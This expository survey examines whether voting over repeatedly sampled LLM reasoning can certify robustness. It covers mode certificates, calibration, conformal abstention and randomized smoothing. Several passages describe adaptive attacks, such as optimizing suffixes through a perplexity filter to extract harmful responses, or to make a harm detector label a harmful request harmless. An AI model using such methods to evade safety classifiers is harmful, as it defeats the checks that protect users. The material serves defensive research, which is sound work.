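# Can repeatedly sampled reasoning give provable robustness guarantees?

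## What a robustness guarantee is and where repeated sampling enters

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, one short unit at a time. People use such models to answer questions, write software and screen other people's requests. Their output can depend on details of wording that a human reader would hardly notice, so someone who wants a particular output can search for wording that produces it. A robustness guarantee is a proof that no change to the input within a stated set can alter the outcome, so any search limited to that set will fail.

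Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each step of this reasoning involves random choices, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. Running the model several times and returning the most common answer is often more reliable than a single run. Whether a large majority for one answer also indicates protection against attackers depends on what varies from one run to the next.

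Two tasks illustrate the difference. In one, a reasoning model labels a request "harmful" or "harmless", and an attacker wants a harmful request to be labeled harmless. In the other, the model solves an arithmetic problem about how much a woman earns a day from selling duck eggs. Her ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so the correct answer is 18 dollars.

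### Attackers, proofs and failed attacks

A robustness claim needs a description of the attacker to have a definite meaning. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this description a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The request detector's attacker wants the label "harmless". Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker understands the whole defence, which security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep freshly drawn random numbers secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution. This exception covers the random draws in repeated sampling.

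The attacker's capabilities determine the perturbation set, meaning all the altered inputs that the threat model allows for a given input. In symbols,

$$B(x) = \{x' : D(x, x') \le d\},$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $D$ measures how far a changed prompt $x'$ lies from it, and $d$ is the attacker's budget. For text, $D$ often counts replaced tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A different threat model might allow any suffix of up to 20 tokens. Either choice rests on the assumption that every prompt in the set still deserves the same answer. In the duck problem that assumption fails at the first step: replace the single token "3" with "5" and the right answer becomes 14.

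A certificate is a proof, often with a stated confidence, that no change in the perturbation set can alter a system's output. If $F(x)$ is the system's answer to prompt $x$, the certificate proves that $F(x') = F(x)$ for every $x'$ in $B(x)$. The certified radius is the largest budget $d$ that the proof covers. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, stresses that such a proof establishes only that the output stays constant, not that it is right, so a certified wrong answer is wrong across the whole radius. Carlini and colleagues also point out that certifying one set of examples proves nothing about examples outside it.

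Empirical robustness is the share of tested attacks that a system withstands. In practice, testers run a fixed set of attacks against each test input and count the inputs on which the model still answers correctly, the procedure described in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). A successful attack settles the matter for its input. A failed one leaves two possibilities open: no harmful change exists, or the attack missed it. The surviving inputs therefore include all the truly robust ones and possibly some others. Certification errs in the opposite direction, since every input with a valid proof is robust but the proof technique may be too weak to cover some robust inputs. If $R^*$ is the true worst-case figure, the share of test inputs on which no allowed change causes a failure, then

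$$R_{\text{certified}} \le R^* \le R_{\text{empirical}}.$$

In the image-classification experiments in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), empirical robustness is higher than certified robustness at every attack budget, as expected.

The upper bound can be far above the true value because perturbation sets in language are so large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and any test tries only a tiny fraction of them. Random trials are especially weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. An attacker doesn't have to find that case by chance.

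For this reason they insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured how much the choice of attack matters. They tried to extract harmful responses to 50 prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, behind a filter that rejects improbable-looking text. When they optimized their suffixes against the bare model and ignored the filter, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, so a tester who stopped there would have reported 92% robustness. Optimizing through the filter and the model together raised the success rate against the same defence to 88.0% with the same budget of 100 search steps, and to 99.3% with 500 steps.

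Chen and colleagues' strongest attack did much worse against defences that randomly alter the prompt, and the three models they tested still refused between 62% and 88% of the harmful prompts. They nevertheless expect the true worst-case robustness to be low, because a 20-token suffix is long enough to change what a request means to a detector, for instance by asking it to refuse and explain the danger. They argue that randomness makes successful inputs harder for the attacker to find but does not remove them. The same could be true of any defence built on repeated sampling, so a high survival rate against attacks is weaker evidence of robustness for such a defence than for a deterministic system.

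### Sampling, reasoning traces and votes

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and all the text so far. The software then draws the next token at random from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most probable token. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, write the step as

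$$Y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid Y_{<t}, x),$$

where $Y_t$ is the next token, $Y_{<t}$ the tokens already written, $x$ the prompt and $\pi$ the model's probabilities. The text that the model writes while working towards its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. When the trace ends, the model gives a response, and a fixed rule extracts the final answer from it, such as the number after "The answer is".

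Many traces can end in the same answer. One run on the duck problem might subtract 3 and then 4 from 16, while another adds 3 and 4 first; both reach 9 eggs and 18 dollars. The probability that the model answers $a$ to prompt $x$, written $p_a(x)$, is the sum of the probabilities of all traces that end in $a$. The answer with the highest probability is the mode. There are too many possible traces to compute these probabilities directly, but anyone who can run the model can estimate them by sampling repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears.

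Self-consistency uses the counting to answer questions. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which prompts the model to reason step by step, samples a varied set of traces, and returns the most frequent final answer. If ten runs on the duck problem give 18 seven times, 26 twice and 14 once, the method returns 18, with a vote margin of five over its closest rival. The winning answer doesn't need a majority, so 18 would also have won with four votes if the other two answers had received three each.

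The method rests on the hope that correct lines of reasoning will reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. In the original experiments, with 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Recent work can use fewer samples. *PoTRE* (2026) used 8 or 16 responses and matched short answers by their exact text. Exact matching was useless for free-form finance questions, so another model call decided which answer was the most common in meaning. The detector avoids this problem because it has only two labels.

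### Three sources of randomness

"Repeated sampling" can refer to three different experiments, and they support different conclusions.

Decoding randomness is the random choice of each next token, which makes repeated runs on one prompt differ. More runs on a fixed prompt give a better estimate of $p_a(x)$ for that prompt, and with enough of them a vote can identify the model's mode at a stated confidence. The mode can be wrong, however, and more votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) reports that wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, for both models tested.

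Input noise is a random change that the defender makes to the prompt before the model reads it, such as masking or replacing some tokens. Because the defender chooses the distribution of these changes, they can calculate how often the noise would turn the original prompt and an attacked version into the same text. This overlap can let the defender extend a conclusion about one prompt to nearby prompts. Randomized smoothing uses it to certify the average or majority result over noisy copies. The model still samples its tokens for each noisy copy, so a single vote can reflect both input noise and decoding randomness.

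The remaining source is the draw of test questions. A benchmark is a sample from a much larger population of questions that someone might have asked, and a different sample would have given a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this effect from decoding randomness with a standard identity. If $A(x, \epsilon)$ is the score on question $x$ with random draws $\epsilon$, then

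$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term on the right comes from differences between questions and the second from decoding. Averaging repeated runs shrinks only the second. If a model with no decoding randomness answered about half of a population of true-or-false questions correctly, its score on random sets of 100 of them would still vary with a standard deviation of 5 points.

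Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, put a number on how little repeated runs of one question contribute to a claim about the whole population. If two runs on the same question have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations, which approaches $1/\rho$ as $n$ grows. They measured how strongly Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured its leading answer on GSM8K and estimated $\rho$ at 0.435. On that estimate, unlimited runs of one problem carry about as much information on the average across problems as 2.3 independent observations.

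Testing a system on randomly drawn questions with known answers supports a claim about its average error. Li and Long certified with 95% confidence that a GPT-4.1-mini voting system errs on at most 10.9% of GSM8K-type problems; its measured error on held-out problems was 3.9%. This bound applies to questions drawn the same way as the test questions, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses questions from the few per cent on which the system fails.

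### What a finite number of samples can establish

All three kinds of claim involve an unknown probability or average that somebody must estimate from a limited count. A common tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. In words: the average of many independent, bounded random quantities is unlikely to fall far from its expected value, and the chance of a large gap shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities. Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, gives the general form for sums. For votes that count as 1 or 0 it reduces to

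$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2},$$

where $p$ is the true probability of a vote for some answer, $\hat p$ is the observed share among $n$ votes, and $t$ is the size of the overestimate.

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small error rate $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives a lower confidence bound:

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}} \quad \text{with confidence } 1 - \alpha.$$

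The true $p$ is a fixed number, so the confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. With $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of the bounds computed across many separate experiments will be false. If the detector answers "harmful" on 90 of 100 runs, the bound is 0.778. With 9,000 of 10,000 runs, it rises to 0.888, because a hundred times as many samples shrink the gap between the observed rate and the bound by a factor of ten. If seven of ten sampled answers are "18 dollars", the bound is only 0.313.

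The calculation requires independent runs. Separate queries of a fixed prompt meet this condition, but Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe note that it fails when runs branch from a shared piece of reasoning. The number of runs and the answer under test must also be fixed before the count begins. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe choose the answer from a separate pilot sample. A certificate that uses such a bound inherits its error rate, and Rosenfeld observes that full certainty would take infinitely many samples.

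Hoeffding's inequality also applies to only one prompt at a time, relating the observed votes on $x$ to the probability $p(x)$. An attacker submits $x'$, for which the model has a different probability $p(x')$. A detector could label a request "harmful" in 99% of runs and the same request with a suffix "harmless" in 99% of runs, and the inequality would hold for both. A robustness guarantee therefore needs something else to connect $p(x)$ with $p(x')$.

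Researchers hold five views about what can make that connection. Some treat agreement among sampled answers as a guarantee in itself. Others add noise to the prompt and derive a certificate from the noise. A third group isolates the votes from one another, so that an attacker can reach only a few of them. A fourth bases defences on the fragility of attacks, arguing that a guarantee may be possible if an attack breaks under small random changes. The fifth group doesn't seek proof for long reasoning and judges it by attack tests instead. These groups disagree on four questions: whether sampling alone limits the effect of a changed prompt, whether a certificate can cover a sampled reasoning trace and a free-form answer, whether the changes that certificates cover match those that matter in language, and how many samples a guarantee needs, including when an attacker tries repeatedly.

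## The view that agreement among sampled answers is a guarantee

People tend to trust an answer that a model gives on nearly every run. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan make the strongest case for doing so, because they prove what the agreement establishes and give its error rate. For one fixed prompt, their stopping rule determines when a vote has included enough runs to identify the mode, the model's most probable answer. They call the outcome a certificate, but "mode certificate" is a clearer name because the guarantee limits sampling error and does not cover changes to the prompt.

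### Why a vote estimates the mode

The argument starts with a user who cannot check an answer because they have no answer key, proof checker or better model to consult. The user can only observe how often each answer appears. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan treat those frequencies as the model's own uncertainty. On that reading, the mode is the best answer to return because no other answer is more likely to match a fresh run.

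A vote finds the mode quickly when one answer is far ahead. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the mode, $p_2$ that of its closest rival and $k$ the number of possible answers. The chance that a vote over $n$ independent runs misses the mode is at most

$$(k-1)\,e^{-n(p_1-p_2)^2/2}.$$

If the answers 18, 26 and 14 to the duck problem have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, this bound falls below 5% at 47 runs and reaches 0.07% at 100.

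The size of the lead is also useful in practice, because an operator can respond to a narrow vote by sampling more answers or checking the answer separately. Problems in MATH-500 are rated for difficulty from 1 to 5, and Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that harder problems produced weaker and more variable leads, although the models never saw the ratings.

The formula has a practical flaw, since nobody knows $p_1$, $p_2$ or $k$ beforehand. A user might instead keep sampling until the lead looks convincing. Ordinary confidence bounds such as Hoeffding's are not valid for this, because every check of the count is another chance for a lead that arose by chance to pass the test.

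### The Martingale Majority Certificate

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC) lets the user check the votes after every run. It works like a pair of betting accounts that each start with 1 unit. Before each run, the procedure identifies the current leader and runner-up, then places a bet from each account. The bet from the "runner-up account" is that the leader is more probable than the runner-up, and it ignores votes for any other answer. The bet from the "field account" is that the leader is more probable than all the remaining answers combined, and it ignores votes for the runner-up. If both bets are correct, the leader is the mode. Sampling stops once both accounts hold at least $1/\varepsilon$ units, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the user accepts. For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 20 units.

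Suppose a vote for the leader multiplies the runner-up account by 1.5 and a vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 0.5. Starting from a balance of 1, eight consecutive votes for the leader raise the account to 25.6, past the threshold, while one vote each way lowers it to 0.75.

The guarantee survives a stopping time that depends on the votes, for three connected reasons:

1. Suppose the bet is mistaken, so the leader is no more probable than the runner-up. Let $q$ be the chance that a vote for one of these two answers goes to the leader. Then $q \le 1/2$, and the expected multiplier is $1.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + q$, which is at most 1.
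2. The same holds at every round, whatever the earlier votes were. The procedure may even change its stake between rounds, as long as it sets the stake before the next vote arrives. The expected balance therefore never rises above the initial 1 unit. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale, and a martingale is the case in which the game is exactly fair.
3. No rule for quitting can make such a game profitable on average. Imagine a gambler who quits as soon as the balance reaches 20. If this happened with a probability above 1/20, the gambler's expected balance would exceed 1, which is impossible.

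Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. For a non-negative supermartingale $M_n$ that starts at 1,

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_n M_n \ge 1/\varepsilon\Big) \le \varepsilon.$$

The inequality covers the highest balance the account will ever reach, so it holds no matter when the user looks or why they stop.

The theorem does not quite establish the advertised 5% limit for whichever answer leads at the end. The published proof assumes that the bet is mistaken at every round, but in a live run the leader can change, and money won on one answer stays in the account when another takes the lead. The practical effect seems small. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, simulated the MMC with a 5% limit and found false certifications in at most 1.4% of trials.

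The number of runs depends mainly on the lead. Among votes for the top two answers, the leader's expected share is $\theta = p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. In a close race with well-chosen stakes, each of these votes raises the logarithm of the balance by about $2(\theta - 1/2)^2$ on average, and the total rise must be $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Only a fraction $p_1+p_2$ of all runs yield such a vote, so the approximate total is

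$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

At an error rate of 0.05, the logarithm is about 3. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the count is $2 \times 0.8 / 0.16 \times 3$, or about 30 runs. With 0.40 and 0.35, it is $2 \times 0.75 / 0.0025 \times 3$, or about 1,800. Lowering the error rate from 5% to 0.1% has a much smaller effect, multiplying either count by only 2.3.

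Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested the rule on MATH-500 with a limit of 100 runs per problem and an accepted error of 10%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, used 74.9 runs on average. Its votes were right on 62.2% of problems, the same share as with all 100 runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter version used 86.5 runs on average and was right on 36.8%. Averages this close to the limit suggest that many problems reached 100 runs without a certificate.

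### When nobody knows the possible answers

The field account works poorly when a model's wrong answers are spread widely. Suppose 18 has a probability of 0.30 and fourteen wrong answers have 0.05 each. 18 is clearly the mode, since it is six times as probable as any other answer. But one wrong answer is the runner-up and the other thirteen have a combined probability of 0.65, so the field account keeps losing money and the MMC will almost never stop. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan describe a version that tests the leader against several runners-up separately, but the user must choose how many.

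CITE, the method that Ota and colleagues propose, drops the comparison with the combined field. The user fixes a candidate answer in advance and needs no list of possible answers. The method has three parts, each of which receives a third of the accepted error:

- A betting account sets the candidate against the runner-up and must reach $3/\varepsilon$, or 60 units at 5%.
- A lower bound $L$ limits how small the candidate's probability can be.
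- An upper bound $U$ limits the probability of any single answer that has not yet appeared.

An answer with probability $u$ has probability $(1-u)^t$ of never appearing in $t$ runs. Ota and colleagues use this to set the upper bound $U$, the smallest $u$ for which $(1-u)^t/u \le \varepsilon/3$. Dividing by $u$ accounts for the number of answers that could be missed, since at most $1/u$ answers can have probability $u$ or more. With 100 runs and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $U$ is about 6.6%.

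CITE certifies the candidate when the account has reached its threshold and $L$ exceeds $U$. A rival that has appeared cannot have more votes than the runner-up, so the account would be at least as large against that rival. A rival that has not appeared has a probability below $U$, and therefore below the candidate's. The certificate can be false only if at least one of the three parts fails, and the probability of this is at most $\varepsilon$.

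CITE's gain over the MMC depends on how scattered the answers are. On one simulated distribution that Ota and colleagues designed to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the mode in 93% of trials within 512 runs. The MMC did so in at most 0.2% of trials, even with 2,048 runs. On the science problems of FrontierScience-Olympiad, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem, and CITE certified roughly twice as often as the MMC at 1,024 runs. On ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room decisions, the two methods' certification rates never differed by more than 5.4 percentage points.

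The request detector has an obvious candidate, "harmful", but a user with the duck problem would have to pick one from a separate pilot sample. Ota and colleagues leave open whether CITE would be as fast if the candidate came from the same votes used to test it. They also say that an answer can be the mode without being correct.

### Voting amplifies the mode, right or wrong

The correct answer plays no part in the MMC or CITE. Li and Long show what follows when it is not the mode. For two answer probabilities $u$ and $v$, define

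$$B(u,v) = -\ln\!\big(1 - (\sqrt{u}-\sqrt{v})^2\big),$$

which grows as the probabilities move apart. If the correct answer is the mode, with probability $p_1$ and a closest rival at $p_2$, a vote over $b$ traces with $m$ possible answers is wrong with probability at most $(m-1)e^{-bB(p_1,p_2)}$. If a wrong answer is the mode, with probability $p_1$, and the correct answer has probability $p_y$, the vote is right with probability at most $e^{-bB(p_1,p_y)}$. Extra traces push the result towards the mode exponentially fast in both cases.

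Suppose the model misreads the duck problem and gives 26 with probability 0.6 and the correct answer, 18, with probability 0.2. A single run is then right 20% of the time, but a vote over 40 runs is right at most 1.1% of the time. The MMC would stop after about 30 runs and correctly establish that 26 is the mode.

Training a model on its own votes can make such a mistake look even more certain. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward whenever its answer matches the most common one. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that the ideal result of this training multiplies the most common answer's probability by a constant factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If a wrong answer has probability 0.40 and the correct one 0.35, a factor of $e \approx 2.7$ changes them to about 0.64 and 0.21, and the number of runs needed for a certificate drops from about 1,800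 to 27. The training often helps when the most common answer is right. For example, a related reward raised the voting accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 62% to 85%. But needing fewer runs does not show that a particular answer is correct.

Wrong modes appear to be common on hard problems. Li and Long sampled nine traces for each problem in MATH-500. A wrong answer led on 28.4% of problems for GPT-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems, and never appeared on about a fifth. Nine traces are too few to identify the mode reliably when two answers are almost equally likely, so in some of these cases the correct answer may be the mode and have lost by chance. More sampling would correct only those cases, so it cannot bring the error rate below the share of problems where the mode is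 wrong.

### Calibrating the vote on labelled questions

Supporters of voting can reply that developers can check the answers to a sample of questions against an answer key. If the most common answer is wrong, it then counts as an error, so the guarantee rests on measured errors. But developers usually try many settings on the same labelled questions and report the best. Li and Long call a complete setting a recipe, which includes the prompt, the number of traces, the stopping rule and the method for extracting an answer. They tested 25 recipes for GPT-4.1-mini on 150 labelled GSM8K problems and computed a standard 95% upper bound on the best recipe's error rate. In 22.5% of random splits, the bound was lower than that recipe's error rate on the remaining problems, because the recipe had done best partly by luck.

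Their remedy comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds the true error of a choice made after seeing data. Before looking at any labelled question, the user gives each recipe a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Suppose the user later picks a recipe with weight $w$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its observed error rate $\hat L$ on $n$ questions and its true error rate $L$ satisfy

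$$\hat L \ln\frac{\hat L}{L} + (1-\hat L)\ln\frac{1-\hat L}{1-L} \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/w) + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{n}\,n(n+1)/\delta\big)}{n}.$$

The left side measures how far apart the two error rates are. The term $\ln(1/w)$ accounts for choosing the recipe after seeing the results, and it is smaller for a recipe that the user favoured from the start, so certifying that recipe takes fewer labels. The inequality holds for all recipes and all sample sizes at once, so the user may stop labelling at any time.

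Li and Long's 10.9% error bound for GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K comes from this inequality. They gave equal weight to voting with one, three, five and nine traces, and chose five using 659 labelled problems. The observed error with five traces was 3.9%, both on these problems and on the held-out ones. The numerator is then about 21.3, the right side is 0.032, and 10.9% is the largest true error rate that satisfies the inequality. Most of the gap between the observed error and the bound comes from the freedom to stop at any time, which together with a technical correction contributes 16.9 of the 21.3. Choosing among four recipes adds 1.4. A sharper method for a fixed list of recipes lowers the bound to 6.7%. On MATH-500, with 250 labelled problems, the bound for GPT-4.1-mini was 47.0% and the error on held-out problems was 29.6%.

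This reply answers the objection about wrong modes, but the claim is now about the average error over questions. A recipe with a certified error of 10.9% can still get a particular question wrong every time.

### What correlated runs can support

The calculation above needs a fresh question for each observation. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that repeated runs that share something support a narrower claim than they seem to. Some systems save computation by writing the first part of a reasoning trace once and branching many continuations from it. Suppose that 70% of opening steps on the duck problem read it correctly and lead to 18 in 95% of continuations, while the other 30% misread it and lead to 26 just as reliably. Over fresh runs, 18 is the most common answer, with a probability of about two thirds. But a system that branches 100 continuations from one misread opening will almost certainly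 certify 26. This happens in about 30% of cases, although the stated error rate is 5%.

In that example, the betting argument still holds for the claim that the answer is favoured given the opening actually drawn. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe distinguish this realized claim from the population claim, that the answer is favoured on average over all openings. They prove that the betting account controls errors about the realized claim. For the population claim, the error rate can approach the share of openings that favour the wrong answer, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

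The same split appears when someone judges a model on a whole type of task from runs on a few questions. The correlation $\rho$ is then the share of the variation in votes that comes from differences between questions. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM8K, ten runs per question are equivalent to 2.0 independent observations, and no number of runs can exceed the limit of $1/\rho$, which is about 2.3.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured the consequences with 30 runs per question. They used ten runs to choose a leading answer and the other twenty to test whether it received more than half of the votes. On 300 GSM8K problems, the chosen answer received 98% of the test votes on average, so the realized and population claims agreed on almost every problem. On 150 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, $\rho$ was 0.480 and the chosen answer received 42.5% of the test votes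 on average. The betting test still certified the chosen answer on 24% of the AIME problems.

Those certificates were probably sound for their own questions, since none was issued for the 101 problems where the chosen answer failed to win more than half of the test votes. But they don't show that the model is dependable on AIME, where its most frequent answer was correct on only 38% of problems. To test that wider claim, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe place one bet per question, using the average vote on that question. This version never certified the model on AIME. If only the total number of runs is limited, the best plan is to run the model once on each of as many questions as possible.

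Their objection limits the MMC but does not refute it. When every run starts fresh from the same prompt, the realized and population claims about that prompt are the same. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured correlation between questions and did not test shared openings, so we don't yet know how often branching systems would certify the wrong answer in practice.

### Abstaining on weak votes

A system can also use agreement to decide when to abstain. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) sample 16 reasoning traces and score each one's quality, for example with a separate model that grades reasoning. They weight the votes by these scores, and the system answers if the leading answer's share of the total weight exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise.

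They set the threshold with conformal risk control, which uses labelled past cases to limit the error rate on a new one. Let $\alpha$ be the largest acceptable probability that the system answers and is wrong. With $n$ labelled questions, the method takes the lowest threshold at which the share of confident errors is at most

$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.10$ and $n = 200$ the limit is 9.55%, so the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong answers. On GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the system answered 95% of questions and was right on 90.1% of those. A plain majority vote that answered every question was right on 82.3%.

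The limit applies to all questions, including those on which the system abstains. With the same $\alpha$, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of the hardest MATH problems, and about 17% of its answers were wrong. Gu and colleagues also prove that abstaining improves accuracy only if right answers pass the threshold more often than wrong ones. A model with many confident wrong modes fails this condition, and the system can then meet its error limit only by abstaining on more questions, including some it would have answered correctly.

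The proof assumes that the new question and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This can be approximately true in ordinary use. Gu and colleagues note that the guarantee holds on average, not for any particular input, and that it does not extend directly to questions from a different distribution.

### One prompt, many questions and an attacker

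The methods give guarantees about either the mode of the answers to one prompt or an average over many questions. Each guarantee depends on certain conditions staying fixed.

| Method | What it establishes, at a stated error rate | Needs correct answers? | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMC (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan) | The leading answer is the mode on one prompt | No | The prompt |
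| CITE (Ota and colleagues) | A candidate chosen in advance is the mode on one prompt | No | The prompt |
| One bet per question (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe) | The model's chosen answers win more than half of the votes on average | No | The distribution of questions |
| PAC-Bayes calibration (Li and Long) | The average error of a recipe is below a bound | Yes | The distribution of questions |
| Conformal abstention (Gu and colleagues) | The average rate of confident errors is below a limit | Yes | Exchangeability with the labelled questions |

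Suppose an operator calibrates the request detector on 200 ordinary labelled requests. An attacker writes a harmful request, tries suffixes until "harmless" wins the detector's vote by a wide margin, and submits the result. This request is not exchangeable with the labelled ones, because the attacker selected it to fool the detector, so the calibration guarantee does not cover it. A mode certificate for the altered prompt would correctly confirm that "harmless" is the detector's most common answer, even though the request is harmful.

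The attack may barely change the average error rate. If the detector's error limit is 10% on ordinary requests, and 1% of all traffic is attacks that always succeed, the overall limit rises only to 10.9%.

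## The view that adding noise to the prompt yields a certificate

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to prompts to relate a model's answers on one prompt to its answers on an altered version. The more often the noise turns the two prompts into the same text, the less an attack can change the average result over many noisy copies.

### Smoothing in image classification

The method comes from image recognition, where an attacker can often change a predicted label by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed it as a provable defence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the strongest guarantee that Gaussian noise allows. They start from a base function $f$, which can be any image classifier, and build a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. The smoothed classifier returns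 the label that $f$ is most likely to give after random noise has changed every pixel a little:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise.

Suppose $f$ gives the label A to a share $p_A$ of noisy copies of the original image. This share is the clean probability. An attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and the defender wants to know how low the probability of A could fall. A large neural network is too complicated to analyse directly, so Cohen and colleagues consider every function with the same clean probability and look for the one where the attack lowers the probability of A the most.

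That worst-case function turns out to be very simple. It divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction of movement, and gives A on the near side and another label on the far side. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. To give A with probability $p_A$, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of the original image. After the attacker has moved the image forward by $d$, only $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d$ remains, so the probability of A is

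$$p_{\text{adv}} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

For any other function with the same $p_A$, the probability of A under attack is at least this large. With two labels, A keeps its majority as long as $p_{\text{adv}} > 1/2$, which gives a certified radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. An attack of size 0.5 could lower the probability of A to 0.61 at worst, while one of size 0.7 could lower it to 0.45 and change the result. With more than two labels and a runner-up of probability $p_B$, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$.

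No proof that uses only these probabilities can cover a larger radius, because the flat-boundary function has the same probabilities and fails just beyond that radius. The theorem assumes nothing about how $f$ works and even allows $f$ to be random, which matters for language models that sample their reasoning.

In practice the defender has to estimate $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues pick a candidate label from 100 noisy copies, then run the classifier on 100,000 fresh copies to get a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, which they use in the formula. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At radius 0.5, the best smoothed classifier was both correct and certified on 49% of the test images, and it was correct on 67% without an attack. At radius 1.0, the best classifier was correct and certified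 on 37%. A distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

These results depended on training the base classifier on noisy images. An ordinary classifier is trained on few such images and may misclassify them, which lowers $p_A$ and shrinks the radius, but the certificate remains valid.

The certificate also applies to $g$, the result of averaging over all possible noise, whereas a deployed system can only take a vote over finitely many samples. Cohen and colleagues have the system abstain when this vote is too close. An attacker inside the certified radius then has almost no chance of producing a wrong label, but can push the vote near a tie and cause frequent abstentions. An operator of the request detector would have to block any request on which it abstains.

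Gaussian smoothing is still used where inputs are continuous. For example, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that process both images and text, and reports certified robustness against jailbreak-style attacks, which try to get past a model's safety training.

### From pixels to tokens

Tokens are discrete, so a defender cannot shift a word by a small random amount, as they could a pixel's brightness. But Rosenfeld points out that smoothing theory applies to any function and any kind of input corruption, provided someone finds a suitable noise distribution.

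Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, found one for attackers who change a few pixels as much as they like. Their method hides most of the image. Suppose the image has $N$ pixels, the defender keeps a random set of $k$, and the attacker has changed $d$. The probability that all the changed pixels are hidden is

$$h = \binom{N-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

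In those cases the original and the attacked image leave exactly the same visible pixels, so the classifier responds identically. The attack can therefore change the probability of any label by at most $1-h$, and a label keeps its majority if

$$p_A - (1-h) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

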